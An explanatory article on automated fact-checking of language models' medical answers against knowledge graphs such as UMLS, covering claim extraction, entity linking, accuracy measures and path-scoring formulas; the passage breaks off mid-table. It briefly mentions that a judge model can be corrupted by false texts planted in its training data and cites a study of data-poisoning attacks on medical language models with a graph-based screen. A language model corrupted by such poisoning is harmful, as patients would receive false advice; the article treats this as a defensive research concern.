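# Checking language models' medical claims against knowledge graphs such as UMLS

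## What is a medical knowledge graph, and how can it check a claim?

A medical knowledge graph is a database that records medical facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Researchers have begun to use these graphs to check health claims made by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A checking program splits a model's answer into single claims, looks for each one in the graph, and accepts it, rejects it or leaves it undecided.

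Suppose a language model tells a patient that "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (a lasting widening of the airways in the lungs). The example comes from *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a checker named FAITH. The checker first rewrites the sentence in three parts: (dry cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis). It then matches "dry cough" and "bronchiectasis" to entries in the graph, which may list them under other names or spellings, and searches for links between the two entries. A direct link labelled "symptom of" would support the sentence. The search may instead find only an indirect connection, through the general entry for cough, or no connection at all. The checker computes a verdict from what it finds.

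The sentence is a claim, meaning a single statement that can be true or false on its own. Even this simple claim is harder to judge than it looks. Bronchiectasis typically causes a cough that brings up a lot of phlegm, and a dry cough is less common, so a clinician might well call the sentence true but misleading.

### Why developers want an outside reference

Language models produce medical answers far faster than doctors can review them, and some of those answers contain hallucinations, which are fluent, plausible statements that are false. Clinical studies with human reviewers are still trusted more, but Zhou and colleagues point out that they are often too slow or too narrow to keep up with new models. Researchers therefore want a way to check answers automatically.

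The older automatic methods compare wording. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer written by a person, but most questions that patients ask have no reference answer. Shared wording is also a poor guide to shared meaning. If the reference is "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis", the contradictory answer "dry cough is not a symptom of bronchiectasis" scores 0.93 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The loose paraphrase "people with dilated bronchi often cough without bringing up phlegm" scores 0.12. A newer score, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of meaning, which helps with paraphrases, but it still measures overall resemblance and requires a reference answer.

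A difference of a few digits can matter to a patient but barely change a word-overlap score. In *KG-Rank*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models facts from a medical knowledge graph before the models answered questions. One question was about the diet of a man with acute kidney failure and liver failure. Llama 2 alone recommended 1.6 to 2.2 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. With the graph's facts, it recommended 0.8 to 1.0 grams. Yang and colleagues warn that the higher range could further strain the failing organs.

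Yang and colleagues therefore added a different test, with a language model as judge. They gave GPT-4 criteria that two physicians had designed and had it compare pairs of answers. On 687 questions about medication, GPT-4 preferred the graph-assisted answer 468 times and the unassisted answer 8 times, with the rest tied. But GPT-4 had also written the answers, so an error it picked up in training can appear in both an answer and the verdict on it. Yang and colleagues name review by physicians as their next step. Zhou and colleagues add that a judge model can also hallucinate, and that someone can corrupt it by planting false texts in its training data.

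A stronger judge model will make fewer mistakes, but its verdicts still rest on what it learned in training unless someone gives it documents to use as an outside reference. A knowledge graph is another outside reference. It is a fixed record, separate from the model under test, where a reader can look up the grounds for a verdict.

### Triples, graphs and paths

A triple expresses a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, in that order. *Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the stored fact (adenoviral pneumonia, has finding site, lungs) as an example. The order matters because swapping the subject and object would mean that the lungs are located in the pneumonia.

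A knowledge graph is a set of triples that share concepts. Each concept is a node, and each triple is an edge from the subject's node to the object's node, labeled with the relation. Formally, a graph has a set of concepts *E*, a set of relations *R* and a set of triples *T* ⊆ *E* × *R* × *E*, where *E* × *R* × *E* contains every possible combination. The graph's builders choose which combinations to include. They may leave one out because it is false, because no source had recorded it, or because it was irrelevant to their purpose, and the finished graph does not show which reason applied.

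A path is a chain of edges from one node to another. Zhou and colleagues write it as (*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂, *r*₂, …, *e*ₖ), where each concept forms a triple in the graph with the relation and concept that follow it. The length of the path is the number of its edges, *k* − 1. An evidence path joins a claim's subject to its object, and the checker uses it as evidence about the claim.

In the cough example, a path of length two might consist of the triples (dry cough, is a, cough) and (cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis). Both triples are true and the path connects the right concepts, but it is weak evidence. Bronchiectasis could cause coughing without ever causing a dry cough, and the same kind of path would connect the disease to every other kind of cough in the graph.

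A direct edge can also be weak evidence. Yang and colleagues quote the triple (myopia, clinically associated with, hyperglycemia), which links short sight to high blood sugar. If a language model writes that high blood sugar causes short sight, this edge shows that some source has connected the two conditions, but not whether either causes the other.

### The parts of UMLS and their purpose

FAITH's main experiments use UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System. The US National Library of Medicine conceived it in 1986 and first distributed it in 1991, according to the review *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years*. A doctor, a pharmacy and an insurance company may use different terms and codes for the same thing, and the National Library of Medicine gives linking those terms as a typical use of UMLS. *An Upper-Level Ontology for the Biomedical Domain* (McCray, 2003) describes the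 goal as providing integrated access to biomedical resources by unifying their vocabularies.

The largest part of UMLS is the Metathesaurus, a database of concepts, their names and the relationships among them. The National Library of Medicine assembles it from vocabularies such as disease classifications, billing codes and drug lists, most of which other organisations maintain. It contains about 3.53 million concepts from 195 vocabularies (National Library of Medicine, 2026). Editors group all the names that share a meaning under one code, the concept unique identifier (CUI). For example, "atrial fibrillation" and the older "auricular fibrillation" both have the code C0004238 (National Library of Medicine, *UMLS Reference Manual*, 2009). A program can use this code to treat the two names as one concept.

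Conversely, one name can belong to several concepts. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, the common cold or, as an acronym, chronic obstructive lung disease. A checker must choose the right code, a step known as entity linking, before it can look for any edge.

The edges come from the Metathesaurus's relation table, in which each row joins two concept identifiers. Every row has a general label such as "broader", "narrower" or "child". Only about a quarter also have a more exact label, such as "is a" or "component of", which the editors take from the source vocabulary. The label describes how the second concept relates to the first. For example, one sample row in the manual lists lung structure, then childhood asthma, then the label "has finding site". The row means that childhood asthma has its site in the lung, so a program that takes the first concept as the subject will store the fact backwards.

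A much smaller part, the Semantic Network, sorts the concepts into 127 broad categories and lists 54 relationships that may hold between categories but need not hold between particular members. For example, it links the category "sign" to the category "organism attribute" by the relation "evaluation of". Fever is an evaluation of body temperature but not of body weight, as the National Library of Medicine points out. The network can therefore be used to check whether a claim has a sensible form, such as a drug treating a disease, but not whether a particular drug treats a particular disease. The remaining part of UMLS, the SPECIALIST Lexicon, comes with tools that handle word forms, so a program can recognise "treats" and "treated" as forms of one verb.

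UMLS was not designed as a reference work on medicine, and the National Library of Medicine (NLM) does not present it as a complete record of medical knowledge. The manual warns that the Metathesaurus is not "a comprehensive NLM-authored ontology of biomedicine", an ontology being a formal account of the things in a field and their relations. If no source vocabulary lists a concept, the Metathesaurus will generally lack it too. The editors carry over the relationships in the source vocabularies and add some of their own, but they do not try to include every relationship that holds. The sources leave relationships out too, since the compilers of a billing code, for example, had no reason to record which diseases cause a dry cough. Where two vocabularies conflict, the editors keep both views. *About the UMLS* describes the databases as multi-purpose and "not optimized for particular applications".

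Three other graphs matter for medical checking. SNOMED CT, one of the vocabularies inside UMLS, holds roughly 358,000 clinical concepts in a strict logical structure designed for health records (Remy, Demuynck and Demeester, 2024, *BioLORD-2023*). Chandak, Huang and Zitnik published PrimeKG in 2023 to support precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient. BIOS is a large public graph built entirely by machine learning.

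### Three findings, four outcomes

A search of the graph for a claim can end in one of three findings:

- **Supported:** an edge or an evidence path agrees with the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the graph contains something incompatible with the claim. If a model recommends a drug for a disease, for example, an edge may record that the disease makes the drug unsafe.
- **Not found:** the graph contains nothing that bears on the claim, or the checker cannot match one of its terms to a node.

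A claim that is not found in the graph may still be true. A developer can treat such claims as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). Under the open-world assumption, the checker can abstain by returning "cannot verify".

When a checker does give a verdict, the claim is either true or false and the checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Two of these are mistakes. A false rejection is a true claim that the checker judges false or unsupported, and a missed error is a false claim that it accepts. The table shows results for a hypothetical checker on 100 claims, of which 80 are true.

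| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 60 | 4 (missed errors) | 64 |
| Checker rejects | 20 (false rejections) | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The checker is right about 76 of the 100 claims, but a program that accepted every claim would be right about 80. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so researchers use other measures. To compute them, they first choose a positive class, the kind of item the checker is supposed to detect. In this example, the positive class is false claims.

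Precision is the share of the checker's detections that are correct. Of the 36 claims it rejected, 16 were false, so its precision is 44%. Recall is the share of the positive class that the checker detects, here 16 of the 20 false claims, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the negative class that it leaves alone, here 60 of the 80 true claims, or 75%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.57.

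The base rate is the share of the positive class among all the claims, 20% in the table. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the same checker, with the same recall and specificity, is used on answers from a better language model, which makes only 20 false claims in 400. The checker catches 16 of them but also rejects 95 of the 380 true claims, so its precision drops to 14%.

If true claims are the positive class instead, the same table gives a precision of 60/64, or 94%, a recall of 75%, a specificity of 80% and an F1 of 0.83. The same verdicts now look far better, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class is positive.

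The choice also changes the meaning of "false negative", which is a member of the positive class that a test fails to recognise. Zhou and colleagues warn that facts missing from the graph can lead to false negatives, meaning true claims that the checker fails to confirm. These are false rejections. Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), also compare the output of language models with knowledge graphs, but their aim is to catch harmful content. In their study a false negative is a harmful passage that gets through, which corresponds to a missed error, while a false rejection would count as a false positive. Their method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

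## How does a checker turn an answer into claims it can look up?

A checker has to extract the claims from an answer and link their terms to concepts in the graph before it can look the claims up. Both steps lose information, and an error in either can make the verdict wrong even when the graph is complete and correct.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a pregnant woman sees the abbreviation "PET" in her medical notes and asks a chatbot about it. PET stands for pre-eclamptic toxaemia, an older name for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. The chatbot replies:

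> PET can cause severe-range hypertension and proteinuria. If you have had it before, your doctor may recommend low-dose aspirin from week 12. Call your midwife if you see flashing lights.

An extractor might produce four triples from this reply.

| Triple | What the triple leaves out |
|---|---|
| (PET, causes, severe-range hypertension) | "can" |
| (PET, causes, proteinuria) | "can" |
| (low-dose aspirin, prevents, PET) | "if you have had it before", "may", "from week 12" |
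| (flashing lights, is a symptom of, PET) | the advice to call a midwife |

The extractor also has to infer information that isn't in the reply. Here it added the relation "prevents", although the reply doesn't include the reason for taking aspirin. This inference is correct, but a wrong one would give the checker a claim that the chatbot never made.

The linker then looks for a UMLS concept for each term.

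| Term | Suitable concept | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PET | pre-eclampsia (C0032914) | PET is also a type of scan, positron emission tomography |
| severe-range hypertension | hypertensive disease | the severity disappears |
| proteinuria | proteinuria (protein in the urine) | little, since this is the standard term |
| low-dose aspirin | aspirin | the dose disappears |
| flashing lights | photopsia (seeing flashes) | a linker that compares spellings may pick the concept for light itself |

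After both steps, the advice about aspirin has become (aspirin, prevents, pre-eclampsia). This triple is much broader than the original sentence, which was about a low dose, from a certain week, for women who have had the condition before. A graph could support the triple even if the chatbot got the dose or the week wrong.

### How FAITH extracts claims

In FAITH, Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract the claims. Their instructions tell it to list every medical term in the answer, then identify which terms are related and how. The instructions include five worked examples that clinicians wrote. FAITH repeats the request over several rounds so that GPT-4o can add claims it missed. It also tells GPT-4o to review its claims critically and remove any it made up.

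Zhou and colleagues tested the extractor on BioRED, a collection of biomedical research abstracts, and DDI13, a collection of text about drug interactions. People had already marked the relations in both. They compared the extractor with QuickUMLS, a 2016 tool that finds medical concepts by matching stretches of text to the names in UMLS.

Every version that used a language model, even one with only a basic prompt, beat QuickUMLS on both collections. The repeated rounds mainly raised recall, the self-critical pass improved precision, and combining them worked best. The choice of model mattered less. GPT-4o did slightly better than Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, and only marginally better than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

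QuickUMLS is a weak baseline, though, because it recognises concepts but not the relations between them. The two collections are also easier in one respect than a chatbot's answers. Professionals wrote them for other professionals, so they contain little of the advice, reassurance and conditional instructions that patients receive.

### Why medical answers are hard to split

Many fact-checkers begin by splitting text into claims. The one described in *MedRAGChecker* (2026) then compares each claim with retrieved documents and a knowledge graph. Much of the early work on splitting used biographies, where a typical sentence is "Michael Collins was a pilot". That sentence is already a claim and makes sense on its own.

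Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedScore* that medical answers can contain sentences a checker cannot look up as written. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false until someone rewrites it as a statement about ibuprofen. "Ice is good for this situation" depends on a situation described elsewhere. "I spoke with your doctor" may be true, but no medical reference could confirm it.

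Conditional statements are particularly hard to split into claims. One answer explained that doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. GPT-4o-mini split the sentence using the instructions from FActScore, a general-purpose checker that its developers had tested on biographies. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two present as fact what the answer only raised as a possibility. The third omits the condition and leaves it unclear who "they" are.

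Huang and colleagues wrote new instructions for medical answers, called MedScore. The instructions warn against each of these faults and include eight worked examples, and the model is given the surrounding text along with the sentence it has to split. For their main test, they took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A language model had expanded the doctors' replies with explanations and expressions of sympathy to make them read like a chatbot's answers. The table compares MedScore with FActScore and with VeriScore, a later general-purpose method. Its figures come from the first version of the study, from May 2025.

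| | FActScore | VeriScore | MedScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 28.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| Answers that yielded no claims | 0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Valid claims in three hand-checked answers | 14 of 75 | 9 of 10 | 28 of 39 |

A claim is valid if it has none of the faults above. FActScore produced the most claims, but fewer than one in five was valid. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims were valid, but it extracted so few that it must have missed much of what the doctors wrote. MedScore extracted three times as many valid claims as VeriScore, although more than a quarter of its claims were faulty. The percentages are rough because the hand check covers only three answers. Huang and colleagues also developed their instructions on the same collection, which may favour MedScore.

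A second test used answers that members of the public had written on Yahoo! Answers. VeriScore found no claims in 54% of these, and MedScore found none in 10%. The answers were shorter and of lower quality than those in the first collection, so some may have contained nothing to check.

Huang and colleagues score an answer by the share of its claims that a verifier accepts, and they found that the score varied significantly with the method used to split the answer into claims. Suppose an answer makes four true statements and one false one, and the verifier judges every claim correctly. The score should be 80%. If the splitter turns the false statement into three slightly different claims, the verifier accepts four claims out of seven and the score drops to 57%. If the splitter omits the false statement, the score rises to 100%.

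MedScore's claims are sentences, so they can keep a condition such as an "if" clause. A plain triple has no place for a condition, so a checker that uses a graph can lose it even when the splitter has preserved it. Listing the medical terms first, as FAITH does, should at least avoid claims such as "I spoke with your doctor", which do not relate two medical terms.

### Matching terms to concepts

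In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model's answer contains "haemoptysis", the medical word for coughing up blood, while the graph has a node named "Hemoptysis". FAITH matches them using a UMLS lookup service, which returns the same concept identifier for both spellings. If a term has no match, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

Abbreviations are harder to match than spelling variants, because the right concept depends on the surrounding text. *LongBEL* (Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin, 2026) gives the example of PET. A linker given only the nearby words matched it to petechial haemorrhage (tiny spots of bleeding). The paper's own linker used the whole passage, which also mentioned a pregnant woman, high blood pressure and protein in the urine, and matched it to pre-eclampsia.

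Everyday wording is another difficulty. UMLS contains many informal names, but patients and chatbots can describe a symptom in more ways than any vocabulary covers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each answer, and FAITH's scores barely changed. But they told GPT-4o to keep the medical terms unchanged, so they did not test what happens when "haemoptysis" becomes "bringing up blood".

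A term can also be more general or more specific than the concept the checker needs. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a patient "was given a vasodilator", a drug that widens blood vessels, when the patient's record lists only nitroprusside. The checker links both terms to UMLS, then connects them using a stored fact, that nitroprusside is a vasodilator. Correct links alone would not be enough. In the LongBEL example, the linker instead matches a specific term, "severe-range hypertension", to the general concept of hypertensive disease. As with cough and dry cough, a fact about the general condition may not hold for the specific one.

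Finally, the graph may have no concept for a term, or the developer may have removed that concept. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, measured how much this depends on the version of UMLS. They ran the popular linker scispaCy on 1,272 medical exam questions from MedQA, changing only the linker's concept database. It linked an average of 58 concepts per question with the 2020 release that comes with scispaCy, and 72 with a 2021 release. Each later release they tried changed the linked concepts for at least 99.4% of the questions.

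Removing source vocabularies had a far larger effect. Several published systems keep only two, DrugBank and the Disease Database. With only those two, scispaCy linked about one concept per question, a loss of more than 98%. A developer who reports checking claims "against UMLS" may therefore be using a small fraction of it.

### How often linkers choose the right concept

Linkers are usually tested on MedMentions, a collection of 4,392 research abstracts. *En-ViMedNER* (2026) reports that experts marked 352,496 mentions of medical concepts in these abstracts and linked each to a UMLS identifier. Remaki and colleagues used a version restricted to 21 clinically relevant concept categories and counted how often each linker's first choice matched the experts'.

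| Linker | What it uses to choose | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| scispaCy | the spelling of the term | 53.8% |
| SapBERT | a numerical representation of the term's meaning | 65.6% |
| GENRE, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | the sentence around the term | 75.0% |
| LongBEL, with the same Llama model | the whole document and its own earlier choices | 79.3% |
| Four variants of the Llama linker combined | a mixture of the above contexts | 80.6% |

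LongBEL works through a document in order. For each term, its Llama model receives the term, the full text and a list of the concepts it has already chosen, and then writes the name of a concept. The program allows only names that exist in the database. Earlier choices can be wrong, and a model that relied on them completely would repeat its mistakes, so Remaki and colleagues trained it on lists that contained realistic errors.

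LongBEL improves on GENRE most where the same concepts recur often, as they do in research abstracts. On three sets of Spanish clinical reports, where concepts recur much less, the gain was less than one percentage point. Even the combined linker was right only 64% to 71% of the time on those reports.

The linkers could perform worse in a real checker than in this test. The test marks where each term begins and ends, and it also gives every linker except scispaCy the term's broad category, such as "disorder". A real checker has to work out both. Because scispaCy isn't given the category, its gap from the others partly reflects a harder task.

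Zeng and colleagues ran a small test closer to everyday use, in which the linkers had to find the terms on their own. They ran two common linkers on the 40 answer options from ten MedQA questions and judged every link by hand. Of scispaCy's 122 links, 47% were correct, 19% were too generic to be informative, and 34% were wrong. The older program, MetaMap, returned 180 links, of which only 36% were correct. But MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy did so for 36. A developer who switches to MetaMap to avoid missing terms must find a way to discard the many bad links.

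Linking fails partly because the answer options are short. Zeng and colleagues examined the data behind QA-GNN, a question-answering system that uses scispaCy and the reduced, two-vocabulary version of UMLS. They found that 3.3% of the questions, which describe a patient over several sentences, had no linked concept, compared with 58.8% of the answer options, which are brief phrases. When an option had no concept, the program inserted the concept for ethanol as a fixed placeholder. Published descriptions of such systems do not mention this, and Zeng and colleagues discovered it by reading the code.

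An extracted claim has little context, so it is more like an answer option than a full question. When a checker reduces the chatbot's reply to (PET, causes, proteinuria), it removes most of the words that would show which PET is meant. It makes sense to keep the full answer available during linking, or to link the terms before splitting the text.

### One clinical idea, hundreds of concepts

UMLS often divides one clinical idea among many identifiers, although "the right concept" has so far meant a single one. For example, chronic heart failure, congestive heart failure and left-sided heart failure each have their own entry. In *CUI-Curate*, Blake, Novak and colleagues (2026) counted the concepts that belong to five such ideas. They gathered candidates with several automatic searches, and two clinicians judged which ones indicated the condition.

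The clinicians accepted 163 concepts for chronic heart failure, 287 for weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle, 321 for fluid overload, 655 for poor mobility and 675 for ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel). Clinicians searching UMLS by hand had found only 30 to 130 concepts per idea.

With so many near-equivalent concepts, two reasonable linkers can produce different results. Blake and colleagues show QuickUMLS and another linker, MedCAT, matching the same clinical phrase to different identifiers. Each edge in the graph is attached to specific concepts, so if the graph connects a drug to chronic heart failure and the linker returns congestive heart failure, a search for a direct edge will fail. A longer path may still connect the drug to congestive heart failure, but Blake and colleagues found that some closely related concepts had no direct connection in the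 hierarchy.

To fix this, a checker could search for the whole group of concepts instead of one, but it is hard to decide which concepts belong in the group. Of the 321 concepts for fluid overload, the clinicians considered only 23 definitive. The other 298 could point to fluid overload, but only with further information about the patient. A checker that treated all 321 as synonyms would accept claims about fluid overload based on facts about something else. The clinicians also often disagreed about what to include. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.35 for chronic heart failure to 0.87 for ischaemic stroke.

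CUI-Curate automates the grouping by searching the graph for candidates and having a language model sort them. GPT-5 kept at least 95% of the definitive concepts that the search had found. The search missed some, although many of those never appeared in a sample of 10,000 hospital notes. The method seems good enough to draft a group for a clinician to review. But Blake and colleagues designed it to find conditions in patient records and did not test whether it improves fact-checking.

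### How the errors add up

A triple reaches the graph intact only if the extractor gets the claim right and the linker gets both terms right. Suppose each of these succeeds 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The share of claims that arrive intact is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. More than a quarter of the claims would go wrong before the checker had consulted a single edge.

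Ninety percent is also a high estimate for linking. The best result on MedMentions is 80.6% for each term, which would lower the share to 0.9 × 0.806 × 0.806, or about 58%. With scispaCy's 53.8%, it would be about 26%. These figures are only illustrations, because a checker's terms may be easier or harder to link than those in research abstracts.

In practice the errors are not independent, because claims from one answer tend to share a subject. All four triples in the example contain PET. If the linker links PET to petechial haemorrhage each time, all four are wrong. If it links PET to pre-eclampsia each time, none of the four has this error. The average over many answers may still be 73%, but the failures will be concentrated in some of them.

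A wrong link is also harder to notice than a missing one. If the linker finds no concept for "PET", FAITH can report the claim as unverifiable. But when the linker picks petechial haemorrhage, the checker searches for (petechial haemorrhage, causes, proteinuria). If it finds no support for this triple and rejects it, the checker has wrongly rejected the chatbot's true statement about pre-eclampsia, even though the graph may contain the fact that would have confirmed it.

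## How does a checker score a claim once it is matched?

Once a checker has matched both terms of a claim to concepts, it scores how well the graph supports the relation between them. The simplest method is to look for the claim's exact triple. More elaborate checkers look for a similar triple, score the path that joins the two concepts, or give the surrounding triples to a trained model. These methods can find support that exact lookup would miss, but they can also count a claim as supported when the graph doesn't support it.

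### Looking up the exact triple

One claim in the chatbot's reply about pre-eclampsia became the triple (aspirin, prevents, pre-eclampsia). In an exact lookup, the program searches the graph for that triple. If it finds the triple, it accepts the claim, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the stored row. If not, the result is "not found". Exact lookup suits claims that are already single edges. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues, for example, used network models to check links between diseases and genes that ChatGPT had generated.

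Exact lookup is too strict for most other claims. A graph may use the label "may prevent" where the extractor wrote "prevents", or store the fact in the opposite direction. A developer can handle both problems with a list of equivalent labels. But no list helps when a relation has only a general label such as "broader", as three-quarters of UMLS relation rows do, or when the graph contains a fact only indirectly.

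Indirect connections between concepts can matter a lot. In *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) built a graph of 3 million concepts and about 23 million edges from Wikipedia's fact boxes. They measured how close each member of the US Congress was to various political ideologies in the graph, then trained classifiers to infer the member's party from those distances. They evaluated the classifiers by AUROC, the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. The classifiers reached 96% to 100% when they could use indirect connections, but only 46% to 66% with direct edges alone.

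### Looking up a similar triple

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or phrase. Programs usually compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for their lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A checker can embed the claim, find the nearest stored triple and accept the claim if the similarity is above a threshold. Alber and colleagues' screen for harmful content uses embeddings to match phrases to the BIOS graph.

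This lets a checker match "prevents" with "may prevent", whose embeddings are close together. But phrases that a checker should keep apart often have similar embeddings too. "Prevents" and "causes" occur in the same kinds of sentence, and "pre-eclampsia" looks much like "eclampsia", the seizures that can follow it. A low threshold therefore accepts false claims that resemble a stored fact, while a high one rejects true claims that are worded differently, as exact lookup does.

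Embeddings can also come from the graph's edges instead of from text. TransE, a method from 2013, gives every concept and relation a list of numbers. It adjusts these lists until, for each stored triple, the subject's numbers plus the relation's numbers are close to the object's. A new triple scores well if the same sum is close to its object's numbers. TransE can therefore score a triple that the graph does not contain, but the score comes with no edge or path for a clinician to inspect.

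TransE has also performed poorly at fact-checking. Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, tested it on 14 collections of general claims, and it did much worse than path-based methods. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it gave five language models of differing medical ability similar average scores. TransE is an old method, though, and newer graph embeddings may do better.

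### Scoring the path between two concepts

Ciampaglia and colleagues expected a true claim to have a short path between its subject and object. They also expected a path through a general concept to be weaker evidence than one through a specific concept. Millions of things are connected to "United States", so a path through that node shows very little about how the two things it joins are related.

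They combined both ideas in one formula. For a path through the concepts *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, the score is

1 / (1 + log *k*(*v*₂) + … + log *k*(*v*ₙ₋₁)),

where *k*(*v*) is the number of edges at concept *v*. Only the concepts between the two ends count. A direct edge has none, so it scores 1. With natural logarithms, a path through one concept with 10 edges scores 0.30, and a path through one with 100,000 edges scores 0.08. The program gives the claim the score of its best path.

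To test the formula, Ciampaglia and colleagues paired every subject with every object, which produced true claims such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" and false ones such as "Rome is the capital of India". They deleted the edges that stated the true claims, so the program had to rely on indirect evidence. True claims outscored false ones 95% of the time for films and their directors, 98% for US presidents and their spouses, and 95% for countries and their capitals. For US states and their capitals, the figure was only 61%.

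A harder test used claims, taken from the text of Wikipedia articles, about where people had studied or worked and which degrees they held. The scores barely followed human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.09 for institutions and 0.17 for degrees, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The formula also leaves out the claim's relation, so it would give (aspirin, prevents, pre-eclampsia) and (aspirin, causes, pre-eclampsia) the same score. This makes it unsuitable for medicine as it stands. Shiralkar and colleagues addressed this by favouring paths whose relations resemble the one in the claim.

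Shiralkar and colleagues measured the similarity of two relations from the graph itself. They counted how often two relations co-occur, meaning that an edge with one label meets an edge with the other at the same concept, and gave less weight to relations that co-occur with almost everything. Each relation then had a row of numbers showing which relations it tends to co-occur with. The similarity *u* of two relations is the cosine similarity of their rows, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both co-occur with the same relations.

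Their new formula, KL-REL, divides each logarithm by the similarity between the claim's relation and the edge leading to that concept. A final term does the same for the last edge. If *q* is the claim's relation and *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the relations along the path, a two-edge path scores

1 / (log *k*(*v*₂) / *u*(*r*₁, *q*) + 1 / *u*(*r*₂, *q*)).

An irrelevant relation has a small *u*, which makes the denominator large and the score low. The table gives the average AUROC for this formula and several alternatives.

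| Method | Eight constructed collections | Six real-world collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best path, relation ignored | 89.8% | 86.7% |
| Best path, relation included (KL-REL) | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Many paths combined | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Two paths combined | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| TransE | 74.9% | 63.8% |

Most of the gain from including the relation came from a few collections. AUROC rose from 62% to 86% on claims about people's degrees, but it changed by no more than about two points in ten of the 14 collections. Combining many paths did not help on average, and Shiralkar and colleagues found that using two paths worked best. Combining many paths was also slow, taking about six minutes per claim on a laptop.

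These results probably overstate how well the methods would check language models' claims. For two of the collections, Shiralkar and colleagues made false claims by assigning people random professions or nationalities. A language model's errors are usually more plausible than that, and plausible errors tend to involve concepts that are close together in the graph.

A path can also help separate true claims from false ones without explaining why a claim is true. Shiralkar and colleagues listed the paths that their program found for true claims but not for false ones. For claims that a city is the capital of a US state, the most common path, which appeared 491 times, linked the city and the state through someone who had died in both.

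### FAITH's formula

Zhou and colleagues built FAITH on this earlier work. FAITH first finds the shortest path between the claim's subject and object, measured in edges. Suppose the path has the concepts *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ and the relations *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁, and *q* is again the relation in the claim. FAITH computes the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the path's relations and the embedding of *q*:

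*S* = [cos(*r*₁, *q*) + … + cos(*r*ₖ₋₁, *q*)] / (*k* − 1)

It then computes a penalty *D* for long paths, general concepts and unrelated relations. The sum covers every concept between the two ends, from *i* = 2 to *i* = *k* − 1:

*D* = Σ [exp(α · PR(*e*ᵢ)) / *u*(*r*ᵢ₋₁, *q*)] + 1 / *u*(*r*ₖ₋₁, *q*)

PR(*e*ᵢ) is the PageRank of the concept *e*ᵢ, roughly the share of time that someone following links at random would spend at that concept, so the values for all concepts add up to 1. The constant α controls how strongly PageRank affects the score, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 100. The similarity *u* comes from co-occurring relations, as in KL-REL.

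The claim's score is *W* = *S* / *D*, and the score for an answer with *n* claims is their average:

(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ) / *n*

Apart from the factor *S*, this is the KL-REL formula with the logarithm of a concept's edge count replaced by exp(α · PR).

Two examples with invented values show how it works. In the first, a direct edge joins the subject and object. Its relation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the claim's relation and a co-occurrence similarity of 0.8. There are no concepts in between, so *D* = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and

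*W* = 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72.

In the second, the path has two edges with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. Both co-occurrence similarities are 0.5, and the middle concept has a PageRank of 0.005. Then exp(100 × 0.005) = 1.65, so

*D* = 1.65/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 5.30 and *W* = 0.55 / 5.30 = 0.10.

The second claim could be just as true as the first, but it scores lower because the graph connects its terms less directly and through less relevant relations.

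### What raises and lowers a score

The PageRank term is meant to lower the score of paths through general concepts, as the logarithm does in the earlier formulas. In UMLS it rarely has a noticeable effect. FAITH's version of the graph has 3.4 million concepts, so the average PageRank is 1 divided by 3.4 million, or about 0.0000003. Multiplying that by 100 and taking the exponential gives 1.00003, a negligible penalty.

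| PageRank of the middle concept | Multiple of the average | Penalty factor | Most concepts that could reach this PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 1 | 1.00003 | – |
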